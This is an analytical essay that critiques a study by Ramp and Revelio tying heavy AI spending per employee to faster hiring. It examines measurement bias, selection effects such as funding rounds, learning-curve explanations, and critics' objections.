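High-intensity adopters had an average of 26.7 employees just before adoption, and low-intensity adopters had 193.4. Part of this difference arises because intensity is measured as spending per employee. A five-person firm that just meets the $100 adoption rule spends $20 per employee, while a 193-person firm spends 52 cents and would need to spend about $6,500 a month to reach $33.67 per employee. If the cut-off is near $9, every adopter with 11 or fewer employees was in the high-intensity group, even if it spent only the $100 minimum.

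The averages imply a monthly AI bill of about $900 for a heavy spender of average size for its group and $540 for a similarly typical light spender. The heavy spender's bill is 1.7 times as large, but its spending per employee is 12 times as large. Most of the difference in spending per employee therefore comes from the number of employees rather than the amount of AI the firms bought.

The adoption rule also excludes many small firms that use AI lightly from the light group. Card data from Chase (2026) show that most small businesses paying for AI spent no more than $50 in July. A five-person firm spending $50 a month pays $10 per employee, more than three times the low-intensity average, but the study would count it as a never-adopter. The light group therefore contains few very small firms and cannot show how light spending affects them.

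The same pattern appears across Ramp's customers. According to Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026), median monthly AI spending per employee in July was $22.79 at firms with fewer than 25 employees and $3.39 at firms with 100 or more. The difference by funding was larger, with a median of $76.29 at firms backed by venture capital and $7.38 at firms owned by private equity.

A survey of executives by Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, found the opposite pattern by size, with the largest investments at larger firms. The survey covered all AI-related costs, including hardware, training and IT support. More than half of the firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee in 2026, or less than $17 a month, which is close to Ramp's median. The top tenth expected to spend at least $2,800 per employee, or $233 a month.

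Large firms may look like lighter adopters in Ramp's data because much of their AI spending goes to their own staff and equipment, or because they get AI through a general cloud contract or existing office software. Some firms classed as low-intensity adopters could therefore be heavy users of AI. If those firms also gained from it, the study would understate the difference between heavy and light use.

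The measure can also be high at firms whose employees hardly use AI, because it includes API tokens and rented graphics processors, which some companies need to run the products they sell. A ten-person start-up that offers an AI tutoring app might pay $5,000 a month for the model behind it, or $500 per employee. Both the bill and the need for staff would rise with the number of customers. The authors could separate this spending from spending on tools for employees if the invoices were detailed enough.

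The study compares heavy spenders with later heavy spenders, which are presumably also small, so size alone doesn't explain the 10.2 percent gap. But size does make the contrast with light spenders hard to interpret, because AI might help small firms grow and do little for large ones, regardless of how much they spend. Comparing heavy and light spenders of similar size, say 20 to 50 employees, would help test this.

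### Temporary dips and seats for future hires

The formula could also put firms in the high-intensity group because they were about to grow. The following cases are inferred from the formula, and the paper has no direct evidence on how common they are.

Both spending per employee and job growth are calculated from headcount in the month before adoption. If a firm that normally has 30 employees loses six just before adopting AI and pays $240 a month for it, its spending per employee is $10 instead of $8, which could be enough to move it into the high-intensity group. When it fills the six vacancies, it appears to have grown by 25 percent. An error in Revelio's headcount estimate for that month would have the same effect.

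Researchers studying whether small businesses create most new jobs have run into this problem before. Chicago Booth's *In Defense of Goliath* gives an example with three firms, in which small firms appear to outgrow larger ones even though all three end up the same size as they started. Firms tend to return to their usual size after good and bad years, so those that are temporarily small then look like fast growers.

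A firm might also buy seats for people it has already decided to hire. If a firm of 20 plans to hire ten more people and buys 30 seats at $25 each, it spends $37.50 per current employee. The hiring plan would then have caused the high spending, rather than the spending causing the hiring.

Under both explanations, headcount would rise quickly, but the gap was still only 2.0 percent three months after adoption. A one-month error in the data would mostly have shown up at once, and firms usually fill vacancies or bring in planned recruits within a few months. These cases may account for a percentage point or two, but they don't fit a gap of 21 percent after a year. The curve would better fit a firm that took a year to rebuild after layoffs, or one that bought seats for a whole year of planned hiring, although firms that are billed monthly have little reason to do that.

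### How comparison firms entered each group

Another possible bias fits the slow rise better. The study assigns each adopter to a spending group using its headcount just before adoption. Some adopters serve as comparison firms for a year or two before they adopt, so their growth during that time helps determine which group they join.

Two hypothetical firms each have 20 employees in early 2023, and both adopt AI in January 2025 at $250 a month. One has grown to 40 employees by then, so it spends $6.25 per employee and counts as a light spender. The other still has 20, so it spends $12.50 per employee and probably counts as a heavy one. During 2023 and 2024, before adopting AI, the firm that grew served as a comparison for light adopters and the other for heavy adopters. Job growth at heavy adopters would look strong next to a firm that hadn't grown, even if AI had contributed nothing to it.

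The near-zero early estimates are consistent with this explanation, because differences in firms' growth take time to accumulate. The bias would start at zero and increase each month, much like the published curve. It would also tend to lower the estimate for light spenders. Comparing growth before adoption might not reveal the bias, because earlier growth affects the group assignments of adopters and comparison firms in the same way.

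The bias is probably too small to explain the whole result. It changes the grouping only of firms near the cut-off, and it disappears if a firm's AI bill rises in line with its headcount. A rough estimate of its size assumes that annual growth rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and that AI bills don't depend on growth, and uses the lognormal estimate above for the cut-off. Under these assumptions, the bias would add about 4 or 5 percent to the gap at month 12, out of the measured 21. Dividing each firm's AI spending by its headcount on a fixed early date would test for the bias.

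### Why two groups can't show a threshold

Heavy spenders averaged $33.67 per employee and gained 10.2 percent, while light spenders averaged $2.78 and had no detectable gain. The paper and Kharazian's letter both interpret these results as evidence of a minimum level of AI use, below which firms see no gains. Two averages can't establish such a minimum, because they would fit a steady rise in gains as well as a sudden jump at $10 or $25.

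If gains were proportional to spending, each dollar spent per employee would add about 0.3 percent to headcount. Light spenders would then be ahead by about 0.8 percent, which is well within the margin of error for that group, so the study would probably have missed it.

Each group also covers a wide range of spending. The low-intensity group combines the bottom and middle thirds of adopters. If the middle third had gained 2 percent while the bottom third lost 3 percent, the average would be close to the published −0.6 percent. The average for the heavy spenders could likewise come mainly from the few hundred firms that spent the most.

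Dividing firms into more spending groups would show in more detail how job growth varies with AI spending. With five equal groups, a threshold would appear as little or no gain in the lower groups and then a clear jump, and a steady dose-response as a gain that increased from each group to the next. The gain might also level off or fall at the top. The estimates would be less precise, however, because each group would have about 1,100 firms and a margin of error of roughly 5 percentage points. With ten groups, the margin would be more than 7 points, and a real threshold could be hard to tell from noise.

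Finer groups still wouldn't reveal what a light spender would gain by spending more. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (2021) explains the difficulty. Let $A(d \mid g)$ be the average effect of spending level $d$ on firms that chose level $g$, with $H$ for high and $L$ for low. The difference between the two groups' results has two parts:

$$A(H \mid H) - A(L \mid L) = \underbrace{A(H \mid H) - A(L \mid H)}_{\text{effect of spending more}} + \underbrace{A(L \mid H) - A(L \mid L)}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

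The difference between what heavy and light spenders gained has two parts. The first is what heavy spenders gained by spending heavily instead of lightly. The second is how much more they would have gained than light spenders if both had spent lightly. For example, a small software company might benefit more than a large retailer from the same few subscriptions. The published results give only the total. Separating the two parts requires a stronger version of the parallel-trends assumption, under which the groups would also have responded alike to the same level of spending. That is hard to assume here because the groups differ so much in size, sector and funding.

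## The authors' explanations: learning and a minimum level of use

Kharazian and colleagues attribute the delay before hiring to a learning curve, and the difference between heavy and light spenders to a minimum level of use below which AI does little for a firm. Both explanations are interpretations, because the study has no data on how firms worked, what they produced or what they earned. In the results section, the authors write that the gains "may follow a learning curve", and they begin their account of the first months with "perhaps". In the conclusion, they write more firmly that the estimates "point to a threshold and a learning curve", but also that the mechanism "remains unresolved". Kharazian presented both ideas as findings in his newsletter.

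### From the first subscription to the first new job

In the authors' account, employees first have to find tasks that AI does well. Good practices then spread to the rest of the firm, which rebuilds its workflows around them. The firm can take on more work only after these changes, and it invests and hires to do so.

At Alder, the 40-person firm from the earlier example, a salesperson might discover in the first month that a model can draft a usable proposal in ten minutes. By the third month the whole sales team would be using her instructions, and by the fifth Alder would have dropped an approval stage that made sense only when drafts took a week. It would then bid for twice as many contracts. After winning a few, it would need more people to carry out the work, and they would start in month eight.

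This explanation is plausible, but it could also account for a delay of two months or two years, so the observed delay of 6 to 12 months is only weak evidence for it.

The widening gap in headcount is also weaker evidence of learning than it looks. If AI had raised a firm's hiring by the same amount every month from the start, the gap would widen steadily without any learning. Learning should make the gap widen faster over time. The estimates for heavy spenders do rise faster after month 3, but then continue at a fairly steady pace until month 18. If learning explains this pattern, firms did most of it within half a year and then kept hiring at the faster rate.

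A better test would compare firms that had more and less opportunity to learn. Kharazian argues that AI spreads through networks. He reports that who a firm's investors are predicts its AI adoption better than its sector does, and that technology companies in California are more likely to use AI than similar ones in New York. If learning causes the delay, firms with well-connected investors should start hiring sooner after adoption, though they may also hire sooner because they have more money. Firms that adopted in 2025 should also have a shorter delay than those that adopted in 2023, since they had more examples to copy. Better models could also shorten the delay, but an unchanged delay would count against the learning explanation.

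### Slow changes in the workforce

Kharazian also told HRD that the delay occurs partly because changes in a workforce's make-up take time to spread through an organisation.

Building a workforce that is skilled at using AI can take years. According to SmarterX's *True or False*, about 2 percent of employees at the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks leave each month, and the company replaces them with people who are good at using AI. Its chief executive, Nikesh Arora, expects this to change 20 to 25 percent of a team in a year and to produce an AI-savvy workforce in three. The one-year figure is about right, since 2 percent a month adds up to roughly 22 percent a year. But if people left at random, the company would have replaced only about half of its original staff after three years, and the other half would have to learn on the job.

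Replacing people changes who works at a firm but not how many, so Arora's example fits a slow shift in the mix of staff better than slow growth in headcount. The heavy spenders in the Ramp study also had few people to hire. Their lead at month 6 was about two employees at a firm of 27, and a firm that size can create two jobs as soon as it decides to, although filling them takes time.

Job advertisements could show whether the delay comes from slow recruitment or from learning. If adopters advertised more jobs within weeks of adoption and filled them months later, slow recruitment would explain much of the delay. If the number of advertisements stayed flat until month 4 or 5, firms had not yet decided to expand, as we would expect if the learning explanation is right. Revelio collects online job advertisements as well as profiles, so the authors could run this test.

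### Chat subscriptions and more advanced tools

The authors attribute the link between spending and job growth to the different tools that heavy spenders used. An employee with a chat subscription has to write each request, check the answer and copy it where it is needed. Coding agents and APIs remove some of those steps. For example, a firm's software can use an API to sort every customer email as it arrives.

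Kharazian and his colleagues think heavy spenders probably went beyond chat to coding agents, APIs and several models or vendors. Kharazian told HRD that many other firms have "a chatbot subscription here and there" that they have not built into their work. The paper also suggests that the tools could lead to jobs outside engineering at software companies, because cheaper coding and debugging make the product less expensive to build, which makes it profitable to expand the whole firm, including sales and support.

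However, spending per employee is only correlated with complex tools, and the authors give no employment results by type of tool. Some heavy spenders may have bought only chat seats. The paper's statement that enterprise chat subscriptions "do not appear to be enough" is therefore a guess about what the two groups bought.

The authors also conclude that a few months of experimental spending is not enough, but they did not test this either. A firm that cancelled all its AI subscriptions after three months stays in its original spending group, alongside firms that kept paying for two years.

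The authors could test the product explanation directly with Ramp's records by comparing firms that spent about the same per employee, some on chat alone and others on agents and APIs. If the chat-only firms grew just as fast, the type of tool would not explain the difference between heavy and light spenders.

### Work that small firms couldn't afford to staff

In the study, 12 to 14 percent of firms with fewer than ten workers adopted AI, compared with about 40 percent of those with 250 or more. But the small firms that did adopt it spent more per employee. Kharazian thinks this is because a small firm may have no engineering or finance team. If AI makes it cheaper to build software, handle administration, analyse data or support customers, the firm can enter lines of business that used to require hiring first. He believes AI adoption generally leads to hiring in this way, because firms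 "can go do more things now."

The argument is about fixed costs, which a firm pays however much it sells. Suppose a new service would earn a margin of $m$ on each of $q$ sales, and setting it up and running it has a fixed cost of $F$. The service is worth offering if $mq > F$. If AI lowers the fixed cost to $F'$, the services that become worthwhile are those for which

$$F' < mq < F$$

For example, a ten-person equipment-rental company could earn an extra $80,000 a year from online booking, but it would need a developer who costs $120,000. With a coding agent, an existing employee can build and maintain the site for $30,000 in time and subscriptions. Online booking is now profitable, and the extra rentals create work for another driver. A national rental chain would have hired the developer years ago because it has far more bookings. AI only lowers the cost of a service the chain already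 runs, which gives it less reason to expand and might let it cut staff.

If Kharazian is right, small firms should gain more jobs than large ones, and many of the new jobs should be in work that AI doesn't do. The paper doesn't report results by firm size, and its results by job function are inconclusive. Employment grew most in sales, but it also grew in administration and engineering, which are both on Kharazian's list of work that AI makes cheaper. The differences between the estimates are well within the margin of error.

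Evidence from large firms gives some support to the size prediction. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, at 5,414 multinational companies with about 8,300 employees on average. These companies had regular contract reviews with GitHub, on dates set before Copilot's business version went on sale in January 2023. A review made it easier to buy Copilot, so the researchers compared companies that had reached their review with companies still waiting. One year after the review, hiring of technical workers was 7.6 percent lower than at the companies still waiting. Total technical headcount showed no detectable change.

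Their framework helps explain how AI could raise employment at one firm and reduce hiring at another. Leaving out a term for how tasks are divided between jobs, it is

$$\Delta \ln L = \Delta \ln T - \Delta \ln a$$

Here $L$ is the number of workers a firm needs, $T$ is the amount of work it takes on, and $a$ is the amount each worker gets done. A firm needs more workers only if $T$ grows faster than $a$. At the multinationals, technical work apparently did not grow fast enough. Raymond and Dillon suggest that smaller or younger firms might expand more when software gets cheaper, which would fit Kharazian's mechanism.

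Their result fits less well with the idea that light use explains the lack of job growth, because companies that bought Copilot generally gave it to most of their technical staff, and technical headcount still didn't rise. Copilot at the time mostly completed code and answered questions, so more autonomous coding agents might have had a different effect.

### The productivity J-curve

The paper's conclusion describes AI as a technology whose benefits depend on complementary investments, organisational change and learning. Economists have long made this argument about general-purpose technologies, such as computers, which many industries can use in many ways. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models what this means for productivity statistics. Much of a firm's investment in a new technology is intangible, and national accounts measure intangible investment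 poorly.

Suppose Alder's 40 employees normally produce $400,000 of sales a month. For half a year, four of them stop their usual work to redesign the firm's workflows. Monthly sales fall to $360,000 with the same payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The four are producing something valuable, a better way of working, but the accounts don't record it. A year later, all 40 are back at their usual work and monthly sales reach $460,000. Measured productivity is now 15 percent higher than at the start, and some of that gain is the return on the earlier investment in the redesign. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J.

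When the three economists adjusted US data for unrecorded intangible investment related to computer hardware and software, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than in the official figures.

The J-curve describes productivity, and Alder went through all of it without hiring or losing anyone. The flat employment in the first months after adoption in the Ramp study is therefore compatible with a J-curve but doesn't show that one occurred. To show that one did, the authors would need evidence that revenue per employee fell after adoption and later recovered.

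McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the pattern in US manufacturing, using Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2021. An increase of one standard deviation in their index of AI use was associated with 1.33 percent lower productivity at first. A second method, intended to isolate the causal effect, estimated a loss of roughly 44 percent for businesses on the margin of adopting AI. The researchers attribute the losses mainly to real disruption and less to poor measurement. Plants that used AI held more unfinished goods, invested in robots and shed workers in the short term. Over four years, however, greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8 percent, while employment across the sector fell by 1.5 percent.

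Ramp's heavy spenders had no early loss of staff relative to their comparison firms, and after one year they were about 21 percent ahead. Some of the contrast may come from the type of firm. McElheran and colleagues found that older plants accounted for much of the loss and that young firms did better, especially start-ups with plans to grow. The technology also differed. A factory that uses AI to spot defects has to fit it into a physical production line, while a software company can start using a coding agent the day it subscribes. This could explain why job growth at Ramp's customers appeared so much sooner, but it doesn't do much to explain why the growth was so much larger.

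### Revenue before hiring

In all these explanations, firms use AI to do more business, then hire because of it. Revenue should therefore rise before headcount, and by a larger percentage. Heavy spenders led in headcount by 20.7 percent after one year. If AI also let each employee get 10 percent more done, these firms would have been doing about 33 percent more work ($1.207 \times 1.10 \approx 1.33$), which should be easy to see in sales figures.

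The authors don't have those figures, but they could check part of their explanation using Ramp's records of what its customers spend on advertising, equipment and suppliers. They suggest that firms make new investments before they hire. If heavy AI spenders also increased their other spending in the first six months, before most of the extra hiring, that would support the idea that the firms were expanding, though it wouldn't establish that AI was the reason.

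*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) gives more direct evidence on learning. It reports a randomised trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups, some of which received information on how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Those start-ups found 44 percent more uses for AI than the control group, mainly in product development and strategy. They also completed 12 percent more tasks, were 18 percent more likely to gain paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue.

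The trial is good evidence for the first half of the authors' account. Finding uses for AI does seem to be a bottleneck, and firms that get past it can grow quickly. But the start-ups did more business with no change in their demand for labour, and their demand for outside investment fell by 39.5 percent. Hiring might have followed later, but the trial does not support the last step of the account, from higher revenue to more jobs.

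The revenue gains were also largest among the top tenth of firms. If gains are similarly concentrated among Ramp's customers, the average headcount gain could come from a few very successful firms, while most heavy spenders gained little.

### How commentators read the delay

Kerravala, a technology analyst, accepts the learning explanation. He describes the first year as a time of experimentation and integration, and expects the payoff once firms have made AI part of their normal work. He advises companies to budget for several years of AI integration and to stop running endless pilots.

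Apart from the study, Kerravala's evidence is dozens of conversations with executives. One was a chief information officer at a Fortune 500 company whose teams were using AI to release more software, close more deals and resolve more customer requests. The example is a useful illustration, but it includes no hiring figures, and a company of that size is very different from the study's heavy spenders. Kerravala also infers that AI doesn't raise productivity until firms build it into their workflows. The study didn't measure productivity, and a light spender could have become more productive without hiring anyone.

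Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology, was more careful. He kept the word "perhaps" when he quoted the authors' explanation, and he pointed out that many of the hiring firms were start-ups or venture-backed companies under pressure to grow. Neither commentator adds data on the cause of the delay.

### Working hours and AI use

*No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026), a note Ramp published on 30 November 2026, examines when businesses use AI tokens. If AI agents worked around the clock, use would be similar every day of the week, and Sunday would account for about 14 percent. Sunday's share fell from 9.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5 percent share of card transactions. Stevens and coauthor Kharazian conclude that employees start and supervise most AI use during working hours.

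This fits the learning explanation fairly well. If employees still direct most of the work, the benefits of AI depend on how well they use it, and a firm that wants to do more with AI may need more employees. It also suggests that few firms were replacing whole teams with unattended agents. But the note has no employment data, and most of its data come from after the study period.

Weekly patterns are also an imperfect measure of human direction. A customer-service agent that answers every email by itself will be busiest on weekdays if customers write on weekdays. The size of the fall is another reason for doubt. If unsupervised use were spread evenly over the week and supervised use followed the same pattern as card payments, about 42 percent of token use would have been unsupervised in 2025 and almost none in 2026. Such a large drop is hard to believe while agents were becoming more capable.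 A change in which firms used the most tokens, or in how many people worked on Sundays, seems a more likely cause.

### The advice to keep at it

In his newsletter, Kharazian tells business owners who have tried AI without seeing gains to "keep at it", because the gains depend on learning and on a minimum level of use. He gave HRD's readers much the same advice. HRD added that organisations that have struggled to connect AI spending with productivity may be earlier on the curve than they realise.

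The study offers no evidence that this works for light spenders. A firm that started with a few subscriptions and spent heavily only after the first three months still counts as a light spender, and light spenders as a group had no detectable gain. They also had time to learn, since the data cover an average of 14.7 months after they adopted AI, slightly longer than for heavy spenders.

A minority of light spenders could have increased their spending and then grown without this being visible in the group's average. That minority was probably small, because early and later spending were closely correlated. The authors could look for it by comparing light spenders that rose to the heavy group's level with light spenders that reached it later. Even then, a firm might have spent more on AI because its business was already improving. A trial that gave randomly chosen light users help with more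 advanced tools would avoid this problem.

The advice is better supported for a firm that began spending heavily a few months ago. The average heavy spender was only about 2 percent ahead after three months, so it is normal to see no extra hiring by then. The study doesn't show how many heavy spenders never pulled ahead, so a firm that has seen no extra hiring after 18 months can't tell whether it is slow or whether AI isn't helping.

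Trying for longer may still be reasonable because it is cheap. At the heavy spenders' average rate, a 27-person firm would pay about $10,900 a year for AI, less than a tenth of one average salary at those firms. Staff time spent learning would add to that cost, possibly more than the subscriptions do.

An owner should also judge the results by measures other than headcount, such as revenue. The start-ups in the trial by Kim and colleagues nearly doubled their revenue relative to the control group without needing more staff. The Ramp study's measure, headcount, would not have shown that gain.

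## Objections: would these firms have grown anyway?

A learning curve and a minimum level of use would explain the study's results only if AI caused the extra hiring. The heavy spenders may have been about to expand anyway and bought AI as they grew. Two critics raise other doubts. Paul Roetzer asks whether growing firms now hire fewer people than they once would have, and Erik Brynjolfsson points out that the new jobs may come at the expense of other firms.

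### Faster growth before adoption

Adopters were already growing faster than never-adopters. Median headcount growth in the year before adoption was 8.9 percent for heavy spenders, 5.4 percent for light spenders and 1.6 percent for never-adopters. Adopters also more often had venture capital backing and paid higher salaries, averaging about $126,000 at heavy spenders and $104,000 at light spenders, compared with $94,000 at never-adopters. A firm with outside investors, well-paid staff and a growing workforce is likely to keep hiring with or without AI.

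Kharazian and colleagues agree that adopters are "highly selected", so they compare adopters with firms that adopted later. Kharazian told HRD that growth speeds up after adoption even among firms that had been growing at similar rates. He told Fortune that many firms in the study were already growing fast and then grew faster.

Before adoption, adopters and later adopters grew at similar rates on average, but the researchers didn't pair each adopter with a later adopter that had grown equally fast. They tried adding controls for past growth and other traits, but left them out because they did little to improve the match before adoption. They don't report how these controls changed the 10.2 percent estimate.

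### Flagged months before adoption

The check covers the 11 months from a year before adoption to two months before. It leaves out the month just before adoption, which is the baseline for all the estimates. Low-intensity adopters showed no statistically significant difference from their comparison group in any of the 11 months, but high-intensity adopters, who account for the headline result, differed significantly in 3 of them.

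Three flags are a moderate warning. Chance would produce three or more only about 1.5 percent of the time if the months were independent, but an unusual headcount in the shared baseline month can trigger several flags at once. The number of flags also doesn't show how large the gaps were. If heavy spenders had been pulling ahead by 3 percent per year before adoption, for example, that might cause flags but would be far too little to explain a 21 percent lead one year after adoption.

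Some other results for heavy spenders have no flags for a poor match before adoption, including the gains in sales staff and managers and the gain in total headcount at Information firms.

A chart in the study also shows adopters and later adopters following nearly the same path before adoption. But it combines heavy and light spenders, and the average light spender is about seven times as large as the average heavy spender. Heavy spenders employ only about 5 percent of the adopters' workers, so they hardly affect the lines. The chart therefore supports the comparison mainly for light spenders, which had no job growth to explain.

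### How a funding round could produce the same pattern

Even if the firms being compared had matched perfectly in past growth, an event at the time of adoption, such as raising money from investors, could have led to both AI spending and hiring.

Cedar and Dogwood are hypothetical software start-ups with 30 employees each and the same past growth. Cedar raises $8 million and immediately buys AI tools for everyone, for $900 a month ($30 per employee). It also starts recruiting, which takes longer than buying the tools. Dogwood raises its money and buys AI 18 months later, so until then it is a valid comparison firm for Cedar.

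| Months since Cedar's round | What Cedar is doing | Staff at Cedar | Staff at Dogwood | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Buying AI tools, planning new jobs | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| 3 | Interviewing | 30 | 30 | 0% |
| 6 | Training its first recruits | 32 | 30 | 6.7% |
| 12 | Filling the last of the new jobs | 36 | 30 | 20.0% |

The gaps at months 6 and 12 are close to the study's 7.4 and 20.7 percent, although AI had no effect on hiring at Cedar. The delay is the time it takes to recruit. Job growth is also linked to AI spending, because a newly funded start-up can afford AI tools for everyone, while a firm that buys a few chatbot seats in an ordinary month counts as a light spender and has no hiring plan under way.

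Comparing early adopters with later ones doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse, because many later adopters may still be waiting for their own funding. The parallel-trends assumption would then fail even though both groups had previously grown at similar rates.

Evidence links funding to both AI use and hiring. Kharazian wrote in his newsletter that venture-backed companies of any kind are more likely than "legacy tech companies" to use AI, and to use it intensely. In *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, Bai (2025) linked 39,000 US start-ups to the profiles of more than 700,000 workers. Funding may rise in a place because business there is already booming, so Bai predicted each area's funding from what its usual investors were doing elsewhere in the country. When funding for one industry in one metropolitan area doubled, start-up employment there rose by 39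 percent. That increase can include jobs at newly funded firms, so it doesn't measure growth at a single company.

*A General Equilibrium Study of Venture Capitalists' Effort on Entrepreneurship* (2024) found that venture-funded firms were 70.5 percent larger than unfunded ones three years after their first funding, after adjusting for initial size, state and industry. If that lead compounded at a steady rate, it would be just under 20 percent after one year, about the same as the lead of heavy AI spenders in the Ramp study. Investors may have picked firms that were already about to expand, but that growth would also look like an effect of AI in the Ramp study.

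At that rate, funding rounds could explain the whole gap only if every heavy spender had raised its first round around the time it adopted AI and no comparison firm had raised one recently. If a third of heavy spenders had done so, funding rounds would produce a gap of about 6 percent after one year, or 9 percent if half of the three-year lead came in the first year. Funding rounds could explain a substantial part of the 21 percent, but probably not most of it. Other events, such as a large new contract or a product launch, could have a similar effect.

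The authors already know which firms have venture backing, so adding the dates of funding rounds seems feasible. They could then leave out firms that raised money within six months of adopting AI and see how much of the gap remained. Among firms that raised money in the same quarter, they could also compare those that adopted AI that quarter with those that adopted it later. A jump in a firm's other spending in the month of its first AI payment would also suggest new funding.

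Kharazian advises young people choosing between two otherwise similar firms to pick the one that uses AI, because it is more likely to grow. This advice would hold even if funding explained all of the growth, since it only requires that AI use tends to accompany growth. But jobs at well-funded start-ups may not last. Bai found that workers were 3.5 percentage points more likely to leave a start-up within two years if local funding had been twice as high when they joined. The likely reason is that start-ups founded in funding booms fail more often.

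### Comparing adopters with never-adopters

The Ramp–Revelio study also compares adopters with firms that never adopted AI. It puts little weight on these results, but they show how much the findings depend on the choice of comparison firms.

| Adopters | Comparison firms | Headcount gap | Flagged months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-intensity | Later low-intensity adopters | −0.6% | 0 of 11 |
| Low-intensity | Never-adopters | +6.5% | 11 of 11 |
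| High-intensity | Later high-intensity adopters | +10.2% | 3 of 11 |
| High-intensity | Never-adopters | +12.6% | 8 of 11 |

Light spenders also appear to gain from AI when they are compared with never-adopters, which removes most of the evidence for a minimum level of use. The difference between heavy and light spenders falls from 0.103 log points to 0.055. But light spenders had already been growing faster than never-adopters in every month of the check, so much of their estimated 6.5 percent gain is probably a continuation of earlier growth. Later adopters, the study's preferred benchmark, are therefore the better comparison.

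The number of flags is a poor measure of how badly two groups match. In the table, heavy spenders have fewer flags than light spenders, even though they had grown faster before adoption and so were further from the never-adopters. There are fewer than half as many heavy spenders as light ones, which makes each monthly estimate less precise and a given gap harder to detect. For the same reason, 3 flags out of 11 may understate the mismatch between heavy spenders and later heavy spenders.

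Changing the comparison firms raises the estimate by about 7 points for light spenders but only about 2 for heavy ones. This implies that later light adopters outgrew never-adopters by much more than later heavy adopters did while both were serving as comparison firms. That is surprising, because heavy adopters grew faster than light ones in the year before they adopted.

One explanation is that many heavy adopters grew slowly until shortly before they bought AI and then began to expand, as firms might after a funding round. Another is that the study sorts firms by their headcount just before adoption, which tends to put firms that have already grown into the light group. Either explanation would mean that the 10.2 percent is partly due to slow growth at the comparison firms. The two sets of estimates cover slightly different months, so comparing them gives only a hint.

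Different growth before adoption is a less likely explanation for the increase in entry-level employment at heavy spenders than for the increase in total headcount. Entry-level employment at these firms was 12.0 percent higher compared with later adopters and 11.5 percent higher compared with never-adopters, and the second comparison has no flagged months. A funding round at the time of adoption could still account for both results.

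### A test of selection at large companies

Raymond and Dillon's two analyses of the same companies show how misleading adoption dates can be. When they lined companies up by the month each bought GitHub Copilot, technical headcount was 1.8 percent higher after adoption, but it had already been rising because future adopters had hired heavily in 2021. When they instead used contract-review dates set before Copilot went on sale, the gain disappeared. The estimate one year after a review was −1.6 percent, which is indistinguishable from zero.

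The review dates seem a fair basis for comparison. Companies with early and late reviews had similar hiring rates and mixes of staff, although those with early reviews were larger. Reviews held before Copilot existed had no effect on hiring, so the dates don't simply coincide with annual budget decisions.

This is a strong warning about relying on adoption dates, but it doesn't show how large the error is in the Ramp study. Raymond and Dillon's first analysis, a traditional regression, included companies that never bought Copilot, so it is closer to the never-adopter comparison than to the one Kharazian and colleagues prefer. In their second analysis, a review raised the share of companies with Copilot by only 19 percentage points after a year, so the effect of Copilot itself on technical headcount could be anywhere from a large loss to a gain of about 10 percent.

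The review dates also show the effect only for companies that waited for a review before buying Copilot. Raymond and Dillon note that companies that bought it without waiting may benefit more from expanding. Ramp's heavy spenders may be more like those companies. Ramp could run a similar test by offering a discount on AI tools to randomly chosen customers, then comparing their later headcount with that of customers who didn't get the offer.

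### Would growing firms once have hired more?

Roetzer, the chief executive of SmarterX, objected on a podcast that fast-growing firms have always hired people, so the question is whether they are hiring at the same rate as they would have three years ago. A company growing 40 percent, he said, might add 30 employees today where it would once have added 300. He called the research "basically meaningless" without that comparison.

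The comparison group partly addresses this objection, because the 10.2 percent figure excludes any growth that the heavy spenders shared with similar firms. The selection problem remains, since the result could still be wrong if the heavy spenders had an advantage unrelated to AI, such as new funding.

Roetzer's example of 30 hires instead of 300 compares a firm's hiring with what the same sales growth would once have required, whereas the study compares it with what the firm would have done without AI. Suppose that without AI a firm of 100 people would have increased both its sales and its staff by 10 percent, but with AI it increases sales by 40 percent and staff by 20 percent. It has hired 20 people, which is 20 fewer than 40 percent sales growth used to require but 10 more than it would have hired without AI.

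Both calculations are correct, but the second matters more to someone looking for a job at that firm, so "meaningless" is too strong. Roetzer's benchmark matters more for the economy as a whole, because the firm's extra sales may have come from competitors that needed more people to make the same sales.

Revenue per employee would help answer his question. If staff numbers used to rise in step with sales, a company that needed 300 hires for 40 percent growth had 750 employees. If it hires only 30, its revenue per employee rises by about 35 percent. The heavy spenders' headcount was 20.7 percent ahead after a year, and what that means depends on how far ahead their revenue was:

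- If revenue was 60 percent ahead, revenue per employee was about 33 percent higher. That would support Roetzer's suspicion that growth now takes fewer people.
- If revenue was 21 percent ahead, revenue per employee was unchanged, and growth took as many people as before.
- If revenue was 10 percent ahead, revenue per employee was about 9 percent lower. The firms would have been hiring ahead of sales, which fits a funding round better than a gain from AI.

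Figures from before 2022 would also be needed, since Roetzer's benchmark is the past.

Data on start-ups are consistent with Roetzer's suspicion. Carta, which manages share ownership records for start-ups, has tracked their team sizes when they raise money. Software start-ups raising a Series A round, usually their first large one, averaged 22 employees in 2022 and 15 in 2024, according to the Angel Capital Association's *Is AI Reducing Startup Hiring?* The average for consumer start-ups closing a smaller seed round fell from 6.4 to 3.5, according to Carta's *Why startup headcounts are getting smaller*. These figures don't include sales, and the Angel Capital Association's article attributes much of the decline to scarcer funding.

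Smaller start-up teams don't contradict the Ramp result. If adopters and comparison firms both became leaner, the method would subtract the shared change. Heavy spenders could have hired more people than similar firms did at the time, but fewer than a firm growing just as fast would have hired in 2021.

### Jobs gained at other firms' expense

Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, wrote on X in June, in response to the study, that adopters "may grow by gaining market share from non-adopters", Fortune reported. Employment could then rise at those firms while occupations exposed to AI shrink across the economy. His own payroll research found job losses among young workers in those occupations.

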